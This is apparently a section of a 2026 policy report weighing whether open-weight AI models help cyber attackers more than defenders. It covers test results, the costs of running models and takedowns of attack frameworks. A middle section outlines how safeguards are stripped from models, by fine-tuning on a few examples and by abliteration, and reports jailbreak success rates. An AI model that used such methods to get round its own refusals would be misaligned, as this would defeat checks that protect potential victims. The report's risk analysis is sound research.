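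Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, draws a broader conclusion in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026): "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His business depends on open models, including some that worry security companies. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* argues that Hugging Face is also a major source of models with no safeguards, citing one company's figure of 22 million downloads in 30 days. The disclosure is more cautious. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but says the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

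### Whether vetted access would have served

Closed providers can reduce refusals for security teams they approve. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organisations early access to its strongest cyber models since April 2026. OpenAI has a "trusted access" programme, but admitted Hugging Face only after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had joined beforehand, it could probably have analysed most of the log with a closed model, perhaps a better one than GLM-5.2.

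A victim with vetted access would still have depended on the provider. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, points out that the export-control order of 12 June took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. A company attacked during those days could not have used either model to analyse the attack. Vetted access also requires the victim to send its evidence to another company. As Robinson notes, Hugging Face may have risked sending it to the company responsible for the attack. OpenAI might then have recognised its own test sooner, but a victim should not have to give its credentials to a suspect.

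Lee argues that a team can fall back on a model it has already tested, but not on an exception process. He helped write the post-mortem that recommends this approach, so he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm.

Vetted access would probably have solved the problem of refusals, but not of dependence. A developer could solve both by licensing its weights to approved defenders, who would run them privately. But each licensee would be another place to steal the weights from, and small organisations would probably wait longest for approval. Few of them could run a model as large as GLM-5.2 anyway, so a dental clinic, for example, would benefit mainly through a security company that ran the model for it.

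A broader argument for open weights is that if attackers have capable models, defenders need comparable ones. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) describes a coalition that Nvidia launched in July with Microsoft, IBM and Dell to build open defensive tools. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, replied that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. This is a serious objection to publishing a model with dangerous biological skills, but it does not show that publishing GLM-5.2 was a mistake.

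### Punish the attack, not the publication

People can use the same model to test a bank's security or to attack the bank. Advocates of openness conclude that the law should keep punishing people who enter systems without permission, but should not restrict publishing model weights.

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about how to disclose software flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two traditions, both of which end in publication. Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes a flaw or tool to force defenders to act. Under responsible disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maker about the flaw privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it.

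An earlier export control illustrates the risk of restricting model weights. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list. Researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw or take part in an international bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. After researchers and large companies protested, the United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the members later narrowed it. The original rule would have burdened lawful researchers heavily, and criminals could have ignored it.

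Agents differ somewhat from older tools such as Metasploit, a popular collection of ready-made attacks. Metasploit also gave many people powerful techniques, but it offered a fixed set of attacks and the user chose the target. An agent chooses many of its own steps, may affect systems nobody meant to target, and takes less skill to operate. Happe and colleagues think society could manage any one of these changes by tightening control elsewhere, but not all of them together. They expect attackers to gain more in the short term, although wider access might help defenders in the long run.

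Punishment also works only if the police can reach the culprit. It may deter a thief in Manchester, but it will do little about Storm-0940, whose members are probably safe from arrest in China. And no prison sentence would make up for an engineered pandemic. Many countries license explosives even though quarries need them, because punishing a bomber afterwards is not enough. The dual-use argument is therefore convincing for a model that makes ordinary break-ins somewhat easier, but not for one that could help a single person kill thousands.

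### Inspection by outsiders

Someone who has a model's weights can query it as often as their hardware allows, examine its internal calculations, and retrain it to find out what an attacker could make it do. No company can stop this work by suspending their account. Much of the case for restricting release depends on such research, including the experiments that removed Llama 2's refusals.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026, argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. It compares published weights with open-source software, in which many people can find and repair flaws. R Street notes that the open-source system Linux runs more than 96 per cent of the world's top million servers.

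The comparison with open-source software is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and see what a line does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Server owners also want fixes to Linux and install them, whereas an attacker prefers the old copy of a model and keeps it after someone fixes the safeguards. Amodei therefore disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

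Developers can also allow inspection without publishing the weights. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour. Invited inspectors may see more than the public would, including training records, but the company decides whom to invite. Publishing the weights allows researchers whom the company would have turned away to inspect the model too. Withholding them loses that scrutiny, and the loss grows with the number of people who rely on the model.

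The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that if the United States restricted Americans' access to Chinese models, the models would still circulate elsewhere and American researchers would know less about them. An exemption for research would address much of this concern, though independent researchers might find it hard to qualify.

### Competition and concentrated power

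A company that builds on a closed model must accept the provider's prices, rules and decisions about when to retire the model. With open weights, the company can move the same model to another host. R Street reports that GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, which matters a great deal to a startup that sends millions of requests a day.

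Advocates also worry about the power a handful of companies would have if they controlled the strongest models. The signatories call such companies single points of failure because a fault, a break-in or a government order at one of them can affect customers everywhere, as the 18-day shutdown did.

Open weights have large benefits, but some of the figures people cite for them are less relevant than they look. For example, the Open Source Initiative points to an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. That estimate doesn't measure what model weights are worth, or what the public would lose if developers withheld only the most dangerous ones.

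Open weights also give more people control over models, but not over the chips that run them. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to keep developers using its hardware. A customer who no longer depends on OpenAI may still depend on Nvidia.

Amodei accepts that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He would require safety tests for the most capable models, open or closed, and exempt the less capable ones that startups and universities produce. The exemption would preserve most of the competition that advocates value, since many businesses do not need the strongest model. But like other rules for the strongest models, the testing requirement might not cover the inexpensive ones that the ARTEX attackers used.

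### Privacy and national independence

Hospitals, law firms and government departments hold records they may not want to send to an AI company. If they run an open-weight model on their own machines, the records can stay there. They can also keep one version of the model for years and disconnect it from the internet.

For many countries, the alternative to open weights is a foreign AI service. According to figures cited by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download an open one, run a smaller version on hardware they already have and adapt it to local languages and laws.

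Gomes argues that falling prices don't remove a poor country's need for open weights. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, so such a country could buy a cheap foreign service. But the provider would still handle the country's data and could cut off its access, as happened to non-American users of Fable 5 in June.

Open weights make a country only partly independent. The country can keep the model it has, but it needs foreign chips to run it and a foreign developer to publish the next one. Criminals who run a model themselves get the same privacy as a hospital that does.

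### Whether restrictions help foreign developers

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Z.AI's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction. R Street treats this as part of a pattern in which developers in places like Jakarta or Nairobi will use Chinese models whenever the United States makes its own harder to get or less reliable.

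R Street adds that withholding a model does not stop its abilities from spreading. Within weeks of the announcement of Mythos, two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open-weight models to produce comparable results on the same software. This finding is useful, though flaws are easier to find once someone has announced that they exist. It also gives some support to the case for restricting weights, because if open models can find the same flaws as Mythos, criminals who download them can too. R Street itself reports that hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to strip GLM-5.2's safeguards.

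The argument is strong against a rule that binds only American developers, but much weaker against one that applies to every model sold in the United States, like the one MacCarthy wants. It also assumes that China will keep releasing open models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering export controls on its own models, and suspects that the period of frequent, powerful open releases is ending. Moonshot published two more large models after he wrote that, so any such change had not happened by November.

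The government can restrict Chinese models and still support open ones. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office proposes that the government bar its contractors from using Chinese models and support open American ones.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes argues that restricting weights may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. If a government makes open models hard to obtain and offers no alternative, he expects users to turn to unapproved tools, offshore hosts and smuggled chips, where auditors cannot examine what they do. The restriction would then reduce the government's knowledge more than it reduced the danger.

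Like MacCarthy, he points out that people can strip a closed model's safeguards through its developer's fine-tuning service. Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A provider can at least monitor such a service, though.

Gomes compares this outcome with two others. A government could restrict weights but subsidise monitored cloud services, which would keep more people on systems where their use can be checked. Or it could allow publication and build the checks into the chips. He prefers the last option, and his proposals include signed records of large training runs and regular compliance checks for the hardware.

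His evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that office workers ignore bans on convenient software, but not that criminals move offshore when a developer withholds weights. Chip smuggling shows that people evade controls on chips, but neither example shows what happens when weights become scarce.

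The paradox also depends on comparable models already being public. If they are, a restriction in one country will push users towards copies held elsewhere, and Gomes is probably right. But if nobody has published a model with a particular dangerous skill, foreign hosts have no copy to offer. His argument is therefore stronger against a ban on using GLM-5.2 than against withholding a much more dangerous successor. The chips he would rely on instead are also years from replacing the ones in use, so a government that chose his preferred option today would have open weights for years before most of the safeguards were in place.

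### The campaign of July 2026

These arguments came up together in Washington in the second half of July. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and American newspapers reported that officials were considering trade blacklists, security warnings or an executive order against open models, particularly Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

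The industry letter appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, led by Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Tom's Hardware, all the model developers among them already published weights. Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August. They included CrowdStrike, which later traced the South Korean bank attacks, and many businesses that rent out GPUs or host models.

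The signatories asked the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They wanted distillation to remain legal, with narrower laws against stealing from closed models. The threat to Chinese models had prompted the letter, though it doesn't mention China.

Startups campaigned separately through the new Little Tech Association. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* describes letters from nearly 200 of them to President Trump, Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The startups asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban on Chinese models. One founder predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies. These businesses know their own costs well, but they are not neutral judges of how much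 a ban would improve security.

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter, and a critic quoted by The Next Web attributed this to its "corporate economic strategy". Amodei answered that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation and compulsory testing. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Both sides had money to spend on persuasion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that the two AI companies spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia.

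A White House official dismissed talk of a ban as "baseless speculation", so the ban that the campaign opposed may never have been close to adoption. The campaign may have had more influence on the testing framework that officials showed companies in August, which initially left out open-weight models.

### What the arguments leave possible

People can oppose a ban on release and still support testing. The industry letter praises rigorous evaluation, though R Street would keep federal guidelines voluntary. Advocates and critics disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but it would come too late for the most dangerous open weights, which cannot be recalled.

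The arguments for open weights also give little reason to oppose most of what responders can do once someone has misused a model. If a criminal rents a server, installs GLM-5.2 and attacks a clinic, the cloud company can close the account without limiting anyone else's right to download the model. The dual-use argument even supports involving the cloud company, since a law against the harmful act can be enforced only if someone identifies the culprit, and the company's records may be the only lead. No argument for open weights counts against patching the clinic's software or isolating its infected computer.

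Some responses to harmful agents conflict with the reasons people value open weights. If hosts read every customer's requests, hospitals and law firms would lose the privacy that led them to run their own models. Expensive identity checks could drive out the small hosts that compete with large cloud companies. Deleting a popular model from every public site would deprive researchers of it while attackers kept their copies, though researchers would lose very little if sites deleted only a version that its uploader advertises for fraud.

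## Whether open weights help attackers more than defenders

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, and the South Korean attacker used another to break into banks. Neither case shows what would have happened without open weights. The attacker might have used a closed model or an ordinary hacking tool, and Hugging Face might have finished its investigation a few days later.

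### Marginal risk and defensive benefit

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second forecast depends on which other tools attackers already have. Tse and colleagues point out that a model adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply by other means. They also report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those alternatives.

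The defensive benefit is the harm that defenders prevent with the release minus the harm they would prevent without it. An analyst can avoid double counting by holding defences constant when calculating the risk and attacks constant when calculating the benefit.

All the figures in the following example are invented. They show the yearly harm from cyberattacks in one country, in millions of pounds.

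| Attackers | Without the release | With the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Professional criminals | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| State groups | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| Total | 340 | 392 | 52 |

Suppose defenders would prevent £150 million of harm without the model and £190 million with it. The defensive benefit is £40 million, so the release does £12 million more harm than good. Now suppose beginners can easily buy stolen access to a closed model, so they would do £60 million of harm even without the release. Their marginal risk falls from £30 million to £10 million, and the total marginal risk falls to £32 million. The release now prevents £8 million more harm than it causes.

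Expected harm also includes unlikely disasters. If the release created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £100 billion catastrophe, that alone would add £100 million to the expected harm, more than everything else in the example. So the comparison can give a different result for a model with dangerous biological skills than for one that only helps with ordinary break-ins.

### How far open models are behind

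The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which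 was almost seven months older.

Tests of the newer GLM-5.3 gave similar results. Barry estimated the model's gap for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had not seen an open model do better.

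Open models were much further behind at the hardest part of an attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best closed models found ways to run arbitrary code through 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

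Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has done better. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the model with Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that on one network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot had said that it cut the model's hacking skills, but if so, the model still performed as well as the leading closed models of June.

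When progress speeds up, the same gap in months means a larger gap in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, so the gap at that time, six to ten months, would have meant tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. By this rough calculation, open models are now fewer months behind the frontier, but the gap in ability has not narrowed.

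### The cost of running them

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. AISI calculated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack.

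The July figures use the developers' prices for hosted models, and a host can suspend an attacker. Running a model privately costs more. The 32 H100 chips that can run Kimi K3 would cost nearly $1 million to buy, at about $30,000 each, or about $2,300 a day to rent, at an assumed $3 an hour each. A ransomware gang could easily afford the rent, but most beginners would probably choose a smaller model or a hosted one.

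### Refusals and how people remove them

The experiments described above show that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with as few as ten examples, and tamper-resistant training has not prevented this. An attacker does not have to write the examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the model produced them itself. Another method, abliteration, needs no further training. A programmer compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, identifies the pattern that accompanies refusals, and edits the weights to suppress it.

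Attackers often need neither method for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the examiners used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack with no stated criminal purpose. AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells Claude, published the research, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. The government tests nonetheless support the finding that Chinese open models do little to resist such requests.

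Evidence on biology is less consistent. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found the model refused some sensitive questions, though fewer than American models did. The two groups used different questions, which may explain the difference.

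Closed models used to offer little more resistance than open ones, as the Ethiopian hacker found, but they have since improved. OpenAI reports that its newer model Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would still have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But each failure gives OpenAI a reason to examine the account. As closed models become harder to misuse, they become worse substitutes for open ones for attackers, so the marginal risk of publishing weights rises.

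### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI tried to estimate marginal risk before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July it delayed the release for further safety tests. Its researchers then trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser and rewarded it for solving problems involved in creating a biological threat. They also trained it on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

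The altered model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk. It did only slightly better than other open models on some biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the release would not add much to the danger, and published the weights in August.

The researchers were right to test the model that an attacker could make instead of the one OpenAI planned to publish. Their comparison with o3 is less useful, because a criminal using o3 had to get past its safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring. A weaker model without either could still have been more helpful. The comparison with other open models is better evidence, because criminals could already use those freely.

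Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight and against a standard that kept changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. People have also made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss that no longer refuse requests. The study is a useful example of a method, but it cannot show whether publishing a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro was safe.

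### What open models may do in 2027

Tests of closed models give some idea of what open ones may do next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened company network mentioned above in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete this network.

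If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to complete Zero Energy between about April and July 2027, counting from AISI's announcement on 1 December. The delay was even shorter for The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed in July. But Kimi K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models, so an open model may succeed once months before it can do so reliably.

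The gap could widen if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models or if closed models improve faster than open ones. A model that completes Zero Energy might still fail against a well-defended company, since nobody was guarding the test network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It also reports that the model passed only 52 per cent of its detection-avoidance tests, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

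### What attackers could use instead

For the strongest attacks, the most important substitute for open weights is illegally resold access to closed models, since the buyer may get a better model than any open one. But the closed model's safeguards still apply, and the developer can close the account behind the resale. There appear to be no reliable public figures on how much access resellers sell, what it costs or how long it lasts. In the invented example, those figures alone determined whether the release did more harm than good.

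Conventional tools can scan a network, guess passwords and exploit known flaws, and the NCSC found that the agents gave a typical attacker no new capability. An experienced intruder can use these tools to do almost everything an agent does, but more slowly. A beginner would get much less done with them than with an agent, because beginners may not know which tool to try next or what its output means.

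The closest substitute for a new open model is often an older one. Uren thinks the Ethiopian hacker could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on local hardware. Nobody has tested this, but it is plausible because he needed only ordinary hacking. If Uren is right, withholding the next large model would do little to prevent crimes of that kind. It would mainly affect attacks that are too difficult for the models already available.

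### Finding flaws and repairing them

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the security company Aisle tested whether small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models it tried recognised one in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. One of them was an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

Aisle had first isolated the relevant code, so the models did not have to find it among millions of lines. Aisle answers that a defender can afford to run cheap models over everything. The R Street Institute quotes it comparing this to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". Somebody then has to check what the models find. If a program has 50,000 sections of code and a model wrongly reports one sound section in fifty, the programmers would have about 1,000 false reports to read.

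The test is good evidence that small open models can recognise a serious flaw when someone shows them where to look. It does not show that they can match Mythos at searching a whole program or building a working attack. This is why R Street can report comparable results even though open models did much worse in the government tests. The difference between these tasks favours defenders somewhat, because a programmer can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

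Defenders lose that advantage if a fix reaches users late. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before it sends users the update. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Giving users the same model would not protect them, because they would still be waiting for the update.

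Many organisations are also slow to install updates once they have them. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, of the known flaws it examined in devices such as firewalls and remote-access systems, organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent over the year, taking a median of 32 days. Those figures predate the record number of fixes in 2026, so they may not describe current practice. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's closed models had already helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws. If slow repair is what most limits defenders, faster updates would help them more than another model that finds flaws.

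Defenders also have better substitutes for open weights than criminals do. A bank can legally buy access to a closed model, prove its identity and ask for fewer restrictions. Open weights help defenders most when closed models refuse the work, as they did when asked to analyse Hugging Face's evidence, or when a defender cannot afford closed models. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A volunteer who maintains a free program could afford many more checks at the lower price.

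### Which attackers gain most

Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and modifying them takes expensive hardware and technical skill. The FBI worries more about people with minimal skill. Both can be right, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for beginners to download. A beginner can also rent a hosted model and connect it to a free framework such as ARTEX.

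Moderately skilled criminals probably gain the most from open weights. They can set up a framework and pay for computing, but could not attack many organisations at once by hand. The South Korean attacker seems to fit this description, because they left the attack's files open to the internet. State groups can already hire experts and write their own tools, so they gain less skill from open weights, though they may value the speed and privacy. This judgement rests on a few cases, because most attacks leave no public record of the model used.

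For hacking, the evidence suggests that publishing the weights of a model near the frontier helps attackers more than defenders at first. Attackers get a capable model that rarely refuses and that nobody can withdraw, while many defenders already have legal access to better models and cannot fix flaws quickly enough. The case is weaker for models well below the frontier, because attackers already have close substitutes and small defenders still benefit from the low price. The size of either effect is unknown.

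### Measurements that could settle the question

The tests so far measure what models can do, but marginal risk depends on how people use them. A better experiment would randomly assign beginners, professional testers and experts to conventional tools, a closed model with its safeguards on, an older open model or the new one. They would attack realistic networks while security staff tried to stop them. A second group of volunteers would defend networks with the same range of tools. The organisers would record the damage, the cost and the time taken, including the time needed to install repairs.

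The experiment would need far more attempts than existing tests. Researchers would need about 290 attempts with each tool to distinguish reliably between a 20 per cent and a 30 per cent success rate. At $42 an attempt, computing for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $12,000, and paying the people would cost much more.

An experiment also cannot show how many criminals will switch to a new model. To measure that, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used, whether it was hosted, resold or run privately, and what the attacker had used before. Staged releases allow a comparison, because the model is available as a service before its weights are published. If attacks with that model rose more after publication than attacks with similar closed models, the release of the weights would be a likely cause. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on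 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. That interval is too short to detect such a change, but several months might be long enough.

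## Whether removals and blocks reduce harm after release

If a capable open model helps attackers more than defenders, at least at first, it matters a great deal whether anyone can reduce the harm afterwards. A takedown or block can remove a harmful tool permanently, delay its users, make it more expensive to use, or put it out of reach of people who lack the skill to replace it. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a takedown may be worthwhile even if it removes nothing permanently.

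### ARTEX after its author withdrew it

ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27, removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026, a day after CrowdStrike linked it to the South Korean bank attacks. *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'* (Cox, 2026) reports that Autumn-27 also said ARTEX would become closed source and get no further updates.

An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November users had made more than 6,900 forks (linked copies) of it, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). For a second article, *I’m not going to remove the repository* (2026), Cox asked several people who were still distributing ARTEX about takedown requests, and the title is one of their answers.

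A popular tool clearly stays available after its author withdraws it. The case is weaker evidence about removal by a platform, because GitHub was still hosting copies in late November. Nobody knows what would have happened if GitHub had also taken down the translation and its forks.

Operators control the ARTEX framework through a console, which is a web page on their own server, and some leave that page open to the internet. The security company Intezer counted 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The weekly number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 in August to between 900 and 1,300.

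The figures do not show that the withdrawal caused the rise, although The Hacker News presents the rise as the opposite of what the withdrawal was meant to achieve. Use was already growing quickly. Intezer had seen 831 consoles by 8 October, and since very few appeared in August, nearly 800 must have appeared in the five weeks or so before the withdrawal, or roughly 150 a week. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the FBI then publicly described how well ARTEX worked, which probably attracted new users. Without the withdrawal, the number of consoles might have been lower or even higher.

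### What a count of consoles can show

Censys, a company that scans the internet, separately counted 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles in early November (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that about 650 of them belonged to two groups of identically configured machines, which leaves about 815 distinct installations.

By this count, many copies were running a month after the withdrawal, so withdrawing ARTEX did not remove it permanently. The count does not measure how many copies criminals were using. Researchers and professional testers run ARTEX too, and Censys stressed that not every installation was malicious. Censys found other tools common in cyberattacks on 155 of the hosts, about one in ten, but professional testers also use some of those tools. The count also misses operators who hide their consoles, so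 Censys thinks the true number of installations is probably higher.

Intezer's total may count the same operator several times, because it counted internet addresses and half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less. An operator who moved to a new server every eight days between the withdrawal and 24 November would have counted as about six consoles. The roughly 4,200 consoles online in the final week are a better guide to current use.

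It is unclear why consoles disappeared so quickly. Hosting companies may have suspended the accounts, in which case the short lifetimes would be a sign that suspensions work. Or operators may have finished a job, moved elsewhere or put the console behind a firewall.

Evidence from decoy systems, or honeypots, comes closer to measuring harm. Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for security problems, found about 4,200 exposed installations of 15 attack frameworks on 23 November. On most days, about 70 per cent of such installations were ARTEX. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) also reports that the nonprofit's honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses running these frameworks between 9 and 23 November, equal to about 2 per cent of the number exposed on a single day. The real share of attackers must be higher, because most attacks never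 touch a honeypot and an operator can attack from a different address. Even so, not every exposed installation can be assumed to belong to a criminal.

### The withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI

In late September the Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework for penetration testing. ThreatBook withdrew the open version on 26 November because attackers were using it, and now offers a closed edition only to verified businesses. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal and that independent forks were still online four days later.

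ThreatBook told users to question the safety of any forks they found. The advice is sound, although the company has a commercial reason to give it because it sells the replacement. A stranger can hide malicious code in a copy, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. Criminals who use forks therefore have to check the code themselves or risk becoming victims, a small burden they did not have with the official version.

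It is too early to know whether the withdrawal reduced the use of CyberStrikeAI. But Shadowserver counted about 500 exposed installations a few days before the withdrawal, so researchers can compare later counts with that figure.

### Model weights that hosting sites removed

In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody leaked the weights through a file-sharing network. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites with unofficial copies, then gave up as the model spread and people contested the requests.

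A larger removal took place at Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models designed to recreate real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given the original uploaders a short time before it deleted anything, which also gave the archivists time to save the models.

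Hugging Face's rules forbade sexual content made without consent, but models for making it stayed up. In July 2025, the news site Transformer sent the company links to all the models mentioned in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and Hugging Face removed only some of them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that such models can survive in disguised or fragmented forms. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also finds that some forbidden models remained available after removals.

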